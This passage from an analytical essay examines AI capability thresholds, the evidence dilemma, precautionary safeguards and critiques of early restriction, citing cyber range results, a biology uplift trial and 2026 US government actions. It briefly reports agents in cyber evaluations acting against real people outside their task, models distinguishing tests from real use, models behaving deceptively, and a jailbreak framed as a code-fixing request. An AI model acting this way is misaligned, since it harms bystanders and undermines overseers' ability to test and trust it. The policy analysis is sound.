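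The choice of score explains many jumps in capability, but perhaps not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks models performed no better than chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain point, and that this held even with gradual scoring.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, 38 per cent more than Opus 4.6's 16. It finished the whole attack in 3 in 10 attempts, while Opus 4.6 never finished it. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 per cent of them to finish 30 per cent of its attacks, and at 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. In real attacks, a model can retry a step or get stuck on one obstacle, but a small gain in reliability can still double the number of complete attacks.

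A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still be dangerous. An attacker who completes 22 of the 32 steps has not taken over the network, so the all-or-nothing score is closer to what a victim would experience. Developers also need the average number of steps completed, which is more useful as a warning because it rises before anyone completes an attack.

### Why test results lag behind

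A developer can know that a model is improving and still not know which side of a threshold it is on. Anthropic has noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer, and simple statistics shows why. Let t be the success rate that counts as crossing the threshold, and s the model's true success rate. The number of attempts needed to tell the two apart with about 95 per cent confidence is roughly:

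n = 4 × s × (1 − s) ÷ (s − t)²

If the threshold is 50 per cent and the model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, about seven attempts are enough to show that it is below the threshold. If the model succeeds 45 per cent of the time, the developer needs about 400. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 400 automated runs would come to about $67,000, which a large company can easily afford. A trial with 400 people would be much harder to run, since it would be at least 40 times the size of a group in Anthropic's planning trial. More attempts also can't remove doubts about whether the test measures the right thing.

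New tests take time to build too. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. A capability that doubles every four months grows 2.4-fold in five months, so a range that is just hard enough for the best models when designers start work could be too easy by the time they finish.

Old tests can lose their value even when they seem hard enough. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

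Testing for dangerous skills can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in which agents acted against real people outside their task. AISI did not resume most evaluation until around 1 October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published the model's Zero Energy results 89 days later. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, from 10 to 13 November, but the findings were not public until December.

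Each of these delays lengthens the time a company must make decisions about safeguards without a firm result. A developer can shorten some of them by testing checkpoints and by building the next test before models outgrow the last one. But if the decisive test needs people, buying more computers can't eliminate the delay near the threshold.

### Do test gains carry over to real attacks?

A jump on a benchmark matters for safeguards only if it brings a comparable jump in the harm people could do. The Zero Energy simulation leaves considerable room for doubt about whether it does. The simulated network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder, and AISI had turned off some Windows security features that didn't work properly in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, and a router error let the models reach protected internal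 services without first breaking in from outside. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI said the models in effect began with a foothold inside the network.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on cyber defence, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The test could therefore understate the danger to those networks. Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

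Real attacks have shown less capability than the tests. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary attackers could not do. The attacks differed in their speed, persistence and low cost. One explanation is that skill in a simulation carries over poorly to real networks. Another is that criminals have not yet had free use of the strongest models, since AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off and OpenAI releases them with the safeguards on. The attacks so far are consistent with both explanations, so the lack of novel attacks while safeguards were in place is not a good reason to drop them.

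Some analysts also doubt that there was an unusual leap in 2026. They put Mythos Preview near the long-run trend on broad capability indices, which combine results from many tests. This supports Google DeepMind's assumption about general capability, but it is much less reassuring about any one threshold. If an index averages 20 skills equally, and hacking ability doubles while the other 19 skills improve by 5 per cent each, the index rises by less than 10 per cent. A developer that watched only the index could miss the doubling. Developers therefore have to track each dangerous capability separately and judge their safeguards against the next model's likely level in that field. The measured steps in cybersecurity are large enough to justify preparing at least one release ahead, but the few measurements available in biology are too noisy to show how far ahead a developer should prepare.

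## What is the evidence dilemma, and does it favour acting early?

When AI capabilities grow faster than anyone can measure them, developers and governments have to decide about safeguards before they have good evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce, for instance after a sudden leap in capability.

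The 2025 edition attributed the dilemma to the speed and unpredictability of AI progress. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), adds that evidence about risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. It also warns that early measures could be harmful, and that acting too early could entrench ineffective ones. It describes the dangers of waiting more mildly, saying that societies may be left vulnerable but no longer mentioning that mitigation could become impossible. Taken alone, these changes make early action look slightly less attractive. But Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable and good evidence even slower to arrive.

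Both editions address policymakers, but neither recommends a policy. The dilemma describes two possible mistakes but not how likely or how harmful each one is, so a developer that cites it as a reason to act early needs a further argument. One is that a company can usually correct an early mistake more easily than a government can. A company can switch off a classifier in a day, while a legislature may need years to amend a bad law. The company still has to choose to reverse its decision, though, and OpenAI set no end date for its early restrictions on o3.

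The problem is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge favoured making decisions that people can correct later, rather than restricting new technology early. By that standard, a filter on a hosted model is a good choice even if it proves unnecessary, and publishing a model's weights is a risky one.

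### Deferring what nobody can foresee

Google DeepMind uses the dilemma to decide which risks to work on. Shah and colleagues rule out waiting for severe harm to appear, but they don't try to prepare for every risk at once. If they can foresee how AI might acquire the capability behind a risk, they start developing mitigations now. They defer risks that no improvement currently in sight would make plausible, because later evidence may show the worry was unfounded and because researchers can design better mitigations once they know how a capability arises.

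Shah and colleagues listed misuse for weapons or hacking among the risks to act on immediately, along with the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research by doing the same kind of work as human researchers. They deferred the risk of an AI system editing its own weights, as well as "goal drift", in which a model's goals change because of what it learns while in use. They judged that current models were too weak at this sort of learning, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of the missing skill.

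Three months earlier, Bengio had noted that o3 had made a breakthrough on ARC-AGI, a leading test of abstract reasoning. Until recently, he and many other experts had thought such a breakthrough out of reach. This one result shows how quickly experts can be wrong about what is foreseeable, though it doesn't make goal drift likely. A company that defers a risk therefore needs to keep checking whether its reason for deferring still holds, and Shah and colleagues recommend watching this skill.

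Sorting risks this way spares the company from building safeguards against dangers that may never arise. It doesn't help with biological weapons, where the danger is foreseeable and the company still has to decide how much evidence is enough. It is also safe only if capabilities improve without large jumps and safety research keeps pace. Shah and colleagues note that it also assumes dangerous capabilities will first appear in the large models of a few developers. If someone could assemble a dangerous system from several ordinary components, safeguards on any one component would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild that component without them.

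### Deciding in advance

Developers can also decide on their response before the evidence arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind consist largely of such commitments.

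Karnofsky's main example concerns an attacker with a college education, no deep expertise in weapons, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The "tripwire" is a model that can advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it can't meet both conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

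People can accept this promise without agreeing about when the danger will come. Someone who expects it next year will expect the promise to require strict safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come will expect the promise to require little more than testing. A written promise also makes it harder, though not impossible, for a company to dismiss an awkward result just before a launch. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4.

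The commitment settles what to do once a model has the capability, but someone still has to establish that the model has it. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, because better prompting, further training or new tools might bring out abilities that the tests missed. A model can also look more dangerous than it is if it has memorised answers to similar questions. He suggests a buffer, much like the precautionary activations of 2025, so that safeguards apply once a model seems close to the tripwire. The company still has to judge how close a model must be before they apply.

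Critics also doubt that companies would act when a warning came. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines what people might have promised in 2020, such as a pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that companies should pause because models have now done these things or come close. This is a weak argument for a pause, because the triggers were chosen after people knew which ones models had met. The post also admits that nobody knows which mitigations would be appropriate, so it doesn't say what would end the pause. Still, it points to a real danger that a sign that would have alarmed people in advance may seem normal if it appears gradually. Writing the trigger down helps only if the company keeps to it, and Anthropic's 2026 policy already gives such triggers less weight.

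### A laboratory trial with novices

Karnofsky said the best test of his example would be to ask novices to make a weapon, give only some of them an AI model, and compare the results. Nobody could run that experiment safely, so he suggested a harmless substitute. The research group Active Site ran a trial of this kind from 26 June to 22 August 2025, the same summer that OpenAI and Google DeepMind activated their biology safeguards.

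*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who were randomly divided into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no laboratory instructions. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

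| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Estimated success on a typical task, compared with internet only | 1 | 1.42 times (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

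It is tempting to conclude that the models of 2025 never needed their biology safeguards. The trial can't establish that, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they actually saw in the internet group, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level:

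n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without AI and q is the rate with it. If p is 6.6 per cent and q is twice that, 13.2 per cent, then n is about 350, so the trial would have needed about 700 people.

The estimate of 1.42 is equally inconclusive. Its interval runs from people being somewhat less successful with AI to their being more than two and a half times as successful. The upper end is just below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the two figures measure different things, because Anthropic was comparing scores on written plans. The trial is still evidence against the more alarming predictions. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it, more than twice as many. A developer that shared their view should now think it less likely that those models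 give novices a large uplift.

It is also uncertain how the result applies to a real attack. Participants were given a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, although OpenAI's experts had seen particularly large potential uplift for people with such experience. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

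AI helps novices much more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The contrast with the laboratory trial strengthens the doubt about written exercises such as Anthropic's planning trial.

The trial also illustrates the dilemma. Its results came out on 18 February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. If Anthropic had waited for them, it would have had to hold the model back all that time or sell it without the new safeguards, and it still would not have had a clear answer. Newer models had also come out by then, and a trial from mid-2025 provides little evidence about them.

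### What can a quiet year show?

A rare event is usually absent even when the risk is real, so if nobody has used AI to carry out a biological attack, that doesn't show the danger is exaggerated. If the annual chance of an attack is 2 per cent, a year without one has a probability of 98 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there is no risk. Because these probabilities are so close, a year without an attack is poor evidence for deciding whether the risk exists.

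Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the annual chance is a and that it is zero. After n quiet years, the probability they should give to the risk being real is:

(1 − a)ⁿ ÷ [1 + (1 − a)ⁿ]

| Annual chance of an attack, if the risk is real | Belief in the risk after 1 quiet year | After 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 47% | 26% |
| 2% | 49.5% | 45% |
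| 0.1% | 50% | 49.8% |

A decade without an attack is strong evidence against a 50 per cent annual risk, but little evidence against a 2 per cent one. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, it would take almost 150 years for the chance of seeing no attack to fall below 5 per cent. If the harm would be severe, even a risk that small can justify a safeguard that imposes little burden.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but each new model may change it, so the absence of observed harm in 2025 is mainly evidence about that year's models. If a company adds safeguards to a model and no harm follows, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked, so the result doesn't prove either the company or its critics right.

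*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. America's shuttles were eventually lost on two of their 135 flights. At that rate, a shuttle has an 87 per cent chance of completing nine flights safely, so Challenger's record was weak evidence that it was safe. According to Casper and colleagues, the record also helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Such warnings can be more informative than the absence of a disaster. For AI, they might include failed attacks, blocked requests and dangerous behaviour in tests. In cybersecurity, there were also real incidents to learn from in 2026.

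Policymakers can use evidence other than past harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends drawing on simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. The principle is sound, but this example, like the Manhattan Project, makes prediction look easier than it is for AI. The laboratory trial's designers and outside forecasters both overestimated how much AI would help.

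### When does a demand for evidence become a way to delay?

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy multiplied in 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that September. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks. They did not oppose all early action, but in a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, they asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. This is reasonable, because expensive measures that are hard to reverse do the most damage if they are mistaken.

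Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof can prevent people from gathering the evidence they need. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to study. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to put off regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 proposal had industry ties that its original version did not disclose.

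The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it can't show that any particular request for evidence is made in bad faith. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence that smoking was harmful, whereas AI companies have warned of a biological danger they admit they can't demonstrate.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper helped write both editions of the International AI Safety Report. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing limits on what developers may do with their systems. But they argue that it is also a reason to hurry with rules about how developers work, such as requirements to assess risks, report incidents and let outsiders test models, because these rules produce evidence and usually cost less. Bommasani, Arora and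 colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, also want policy to help generate evidence, and suggest that governments respond to expert disagreement by gathering evidence faster.

The same distinction applies to a developer's own safeguards. Limited evidence is a good reason to start monitoring early, because monitoring shows how often people try to misuse a model and has little effect on most users. It is a weaker reason to block answers or restrict access, which limits what legitimate users can do and may teach the company less. For example, if a classifier blocks an answer, nobody finds out whether that answer would have helped an attacker.

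Acting early can also weaken a company's incentive to find out whether a safeguard is needed, because it can sell the protected model either way. To counter this, a company that activates a safeguard as a precaution could announce when it will test the need for it and which result would lead it to remove the safeguard. For biology, the test might be a laboratory trial with hundreds of people. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund Active Site's trial, could split the cost of a larger one among its members.

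## What do defenders of permissionless innovation object?

Defenders of permissionless innovation expect that most early restrictions, including safeguards a company adopts itself, will rest on thin evidence and that no one will check whether they were needed. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has defended permissionless innovation for decades. He applied the argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), published by the Technology Liberation Front.

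Thierer wants the law to let people experiment with innovations without asking permission, unless someone proves that an innovation is harmful. If a product does harm, victims can sue, regulators can order a recall and consumer protection agencies can step in. He thinks these remedies generally work better than restrictions imposed in advance, because many failures come to light only in use. A rule written beforehand can restrict harmless products and still miss the harm that does occur.

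Thierer allows exceptions. The 2022 essay reserves the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He puts autonomous weapons in this category and accepts some limits on nuclear and chemical technology. In a later R Street Institute *Weekend Interview*, he gave much the same list with "and" in place of "or", so that a harm would have to be probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic all at once.

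Whether biological weapons meet Thierer's test depends on this choice of word. A pandemic started with a model's help would be irreversible and catastrophic, which is enough under the 2022 wording. The later wording also requires it to be highly probable, and no developer claims that it is. Thierer's own method favours the 2022 wording, because he asks for risk analysis that weighs costs against benefits. By the break-even rule, a low-cost safeguard against a huge harm can be worthwhile even if the chance of that harm is one in a thousand. Thierer also wrote the test for extreme controls, and a narrow classifier is far less restrictive than those.

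### Wildavsky and Sunstein

Thierer borrows much of his reasoning from Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). In a passage quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, Wildavsky attacks the ideal of "trial without error". He argues that someone who must know how an action will turn out before taking it can never act. If trying new things becomes harder, people also stay with what they have, including its dangers. For example, a safer medicine can replace a riskier one only after somebody has tried it. Wildavsky thinks people create safety through trial and error, so a ban on risky trials also prevents the safety improvements that would have come from them.

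The argument assumes that people survive their errors and can learn from them, which is why Google DeepMind makes an exception for severe harm. Wildavsky also supported anticipation where people could predict a danger well and knew how to prevent it. Developers meet his condition only in part, because they can describe how a model might help someone make a biological weapon but cannot say how likely that is.

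The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A strong precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm. But doing nothing may cause serious harm too, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject every option. A country that gives up nuclear power for safety may burn more coal. An AI model that refuses questions about viruses might prevent an attack or delay a vaccine, so the principle rules out both answering and refusing.

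Some proposals come close to the strong principle. Reason describes a Hawaii bill that called for preventive regulation even where the evidence of risk was speculative, and required AI developers to prove their products safe. Anthropic's policy also put the burden of proof on the developer, but failing to meet it had much milder consequences, since Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections. Sunstein's objection has little force against that policy. He also proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for disasters whose probability nobody can estimate, so his position is closer to OpenAI's criteria than to Thierer's later wording.

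### Speculative threats

Thierer argued in the R Street interview that a policy based on hypothetical worst cases prevents good outcomes. The complaint is fair about biology, where the results of the laboratory trial with novices fell short of forecasters' expectations. The developers' best reply is that criteria such as OpenAI's already exclude dangers that nobody can trace or test, and that an uncertain risk may still be large enough to matter.

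The complaint that AI harms are speculative lost much of its force for hacking in April 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) notes that Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase all joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to fix the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. The chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called an urgent meeting of bank leaders. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, but companies with access to Mythos could check the claim against their own software. By mid-2026, it was reasonable to call estimates of biological uplift speculative, but not the models' ability to find security holes.

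### Lives lost to delay

Accelerationists, who want faster AI development and oppose most restrictions on it, make the harshest moral case against caution. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He also listed the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress.

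Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* supports the same point with a historical case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the article, experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. The article was a reply to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who had said the administration was considering requiring advanced AI models to be proven safe before release, as drugs are.

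The comparison fits a delayed model better than a filtered one. A rough measure of what a safeguard costs users is:

loss = share of the model's value withheld × time for which it is withheld

By this measure, withholding an entire model for three months loses as much value as blocking 1 per cent of its value for 25 years. But the value isn't spread evenly, although the calculation treats it as if it were. A biology filter mostly affects biologists, who may be working on the cures Andreessen has in mind, so developers need to give vetted researchers fuller access.

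The drug example also rests on firmer evidence than most claims about AI. Researchers could estimate the deaths because they knew how many patients had the disease and how well the drug worked. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a discovery that a blocked answer might have led to. Anyone who gives speculative harms little weight should give speculative cures little weight too. The objection is strong against withholding a model or halting development, but much weaker against a narrow filter with working exemptions.

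### Rules that outlast their reasons

Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte that found the US government had never updated 68 per cent of its regulations and had updated another 17 per cent only once. A threshold based on today's best guess could therefore bind developers long after that guess has proved wrong.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how several regulatory thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training that the rules' designers had not anticipated. Thresholds can also become too broad, because as computing gets cheaper, one set at today's frontier will cover ordinary models from small companies. Dean Ball, who went on to advise the Trump administration on AI, would rather regulate frontier firms than particular models.

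Developers can reply that they revise their own rules far more often than governments do, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. Thierer's objection is a good one against detailed statutes, which are hard to revise. But the ease of revising company policies also makes them too easy to weaken, as Anthropic's late change to its security standard for Opus 4 suggests.

### Is existing law enough?

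Fraud and hacking are crimes with or without AI, and product liability law already covers many defective goods. Reason quotes the researcher Jeremy Howard, who compares an AI model to a word processor or a web browser. He argues that the maker of such a tool can't prevent all misuse, and that if the law held makers liable for it, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build these tools.

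The comparison with word processors fails for a model that runs on its developer's computers. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor requests and refuse some of them, whereas the maker of a word processor doesn't see what people type. The comparison works better for open-weight models, whose developers have given up that control.

Lawsuits are also a weaker deterrent to severe harm, because courts can't make a company pay more than it is worth. A company worth $200 billion that contributed to a $1 trillion disaster could pay at most a fifth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it only part of the incentive it should have. Courts may also be unable to punish the attacker, who might be dead, anonymous or employed by a foreign government. Ball doesn't oppose laws against harmful uses, but considers them insufficient on their own. He observes that only the developer can take primary responsibility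 for tasks such as resisting jailbreaks and monitoring use.

Existing law deals well with most everyday misuse but poorly with catastrophes. Pointing to it is also a weak argument against voluntary safeguards, because liability works partly by making companies careful before anything goes wrong. A developer that filters dangerous answers for fear of being sued is responding to the law as Thierer would want.

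### Caution that protects incumbents

Thierer warns that AI companies may use regulation to build a "moat" that keeps competitors out. Vice President JD Vance raised the same suspicion in Paris in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* argues that open AI can support permissionless innovation and counter market concentration. The firm invests in start-ups that would gain from this, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

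A company that restrains only itself takes on a burden without shutting out competitors, who remain free to do as they like. Whether its restraint then achieves anything is a separate problem. Suspicion of a commercial motive is better founded when a safeguard also protects the company's business. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes such a case. Safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model, passed risky requests to a weaker model and told users so. They also switched models in response to suspected attempts to copy Fable 5 through distillation, but without telling users. Researchers accused Anthropic of hampering open-source work, and the company apologised and changed the safeguard.

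Developers have a safety reason to prevent distillation, because it can spread dangerous abilities. But distillation also creates cheaper competitors, and outsiders can't tell which concern mattered more. A developer that wants the public to accept measures against distillation as a precaution should at least disclose them from the start.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach similar conclusions without sharing Thierer's politics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even very capable tools. That would leave time to adapt. They accept that AI can cause harm, but doubt that the model is the best place to prevent it.

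Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that harm depends on context. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. An email filter or a web browser that recognises fraudulent sites is more likely to stop the theft. They also oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They consider such limits hard to enforce and likely to create single points of failure, since a society that relied on them would be unprepared if a model leaked. They recommend resilience, meaning stronger defences, better reporting of incidents and more technical expertise in government. Most of these measures would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous.

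The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 illustrates the problem of context. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the reported jailbreak as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. Cybersecurity defenders do this every day, but a criminal could make the same request to find a way in. No classifier can reliably tell a defender from a criminal by the words alone.

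Biology is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus are recognisable for what they are, and there are fewer later defences against them than against a fraudulent email. Resilience also takes time to build, as the slow patching of the flaws found by Mythos Preview showed. But an attacker can adopt a new tool without waiting for a large organisation to change its habits. Safeguards on the model can hold back some attackers while other people strengthen their defences, so the two approaches are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies to a developer or government that treats the safeguard as a substitute for the defences.

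### Can a firm violate permissionless innovation by restraining itself?

As a political doctrine, permissionless innovation concerns what the state may forbid, so a company that chooses to filter its own product is using the freedom Thierer defends. He favours industry standards and other informal arrangements over regulation, and accepts that developers should build good practices into their systems. On this reading, he has no objection to the safeguards Anthropic put on Opus 4, and may even count them as evidence that companies can behave responsibly without a law.

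Wildavsky's argument about learning applies to companies as well as regulators, because people lose the useful knowledge a blocked experiment would have produced no matter who blocked it. A company's restriction does less damage as long as others remain free to try what it refuses to do, but that is less likely when there are few companies. A virologist who needs a frontier model has few suppliers, and if all of them vet their users, she needs permission to do her work even though no government requires it.

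In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. OpenAI itself chooses who may use its strongest cyber tools, but a customer it rejects can try a competitor. Government restrictions can remove that option by covering the competitor too.

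### Company thresholds in law

A company's private rules can also become legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. Because the law holds each company to its own promises, California did not have to decide which capabilities are dangerous. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to have safety frameworks.

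The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers define their own risk tiers, much as they already did in their frameworks.

Once a regulator can enforce a published threshold, promising a precise one becomes legally riskier, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to publish a vaguer one. Anthropic gave yes-or-no thresholds less weight in February 2026, a month after California's law took effect, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the law caused the change. The American rules may also change again. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would set up a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws.

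### Mythos, Fable and the US government

The US government moved faster than the legislatures, and mostly without new law.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | White House opposes wider access to Mythos | None, an informal objection |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 sets up testing and early government access | Voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law |
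| By 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners | None, a government request |
| 26 June | Selected US organisations regain Mythos 5 | Permission from the Commerce Department |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls | Letter recording Anthropic's commitments |

Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview and wanted to add roughly 70 more. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that officials objected on security grounds. Some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing down the government's own work. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg. The second objection was about the government's priority as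 a customer rather than preventing harm, and Anthropic's precautionary limit on access gave the government an opening to ask for that priority.

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the process more formal. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The same section bars reading this arrangement as authority for mandatory licensing.

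The threshold works much like those in the developers' frameworks, except that the public can't read it. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes a critic who points out that most lab staff lack security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the order covers the model they are training.

Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence anyway, under a different law. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that a particular export needs government approval. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the requirement an unprecedented use of export control law, because it reached people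 who merely used a model. To comply, Anthropic shut down both models for every customer.

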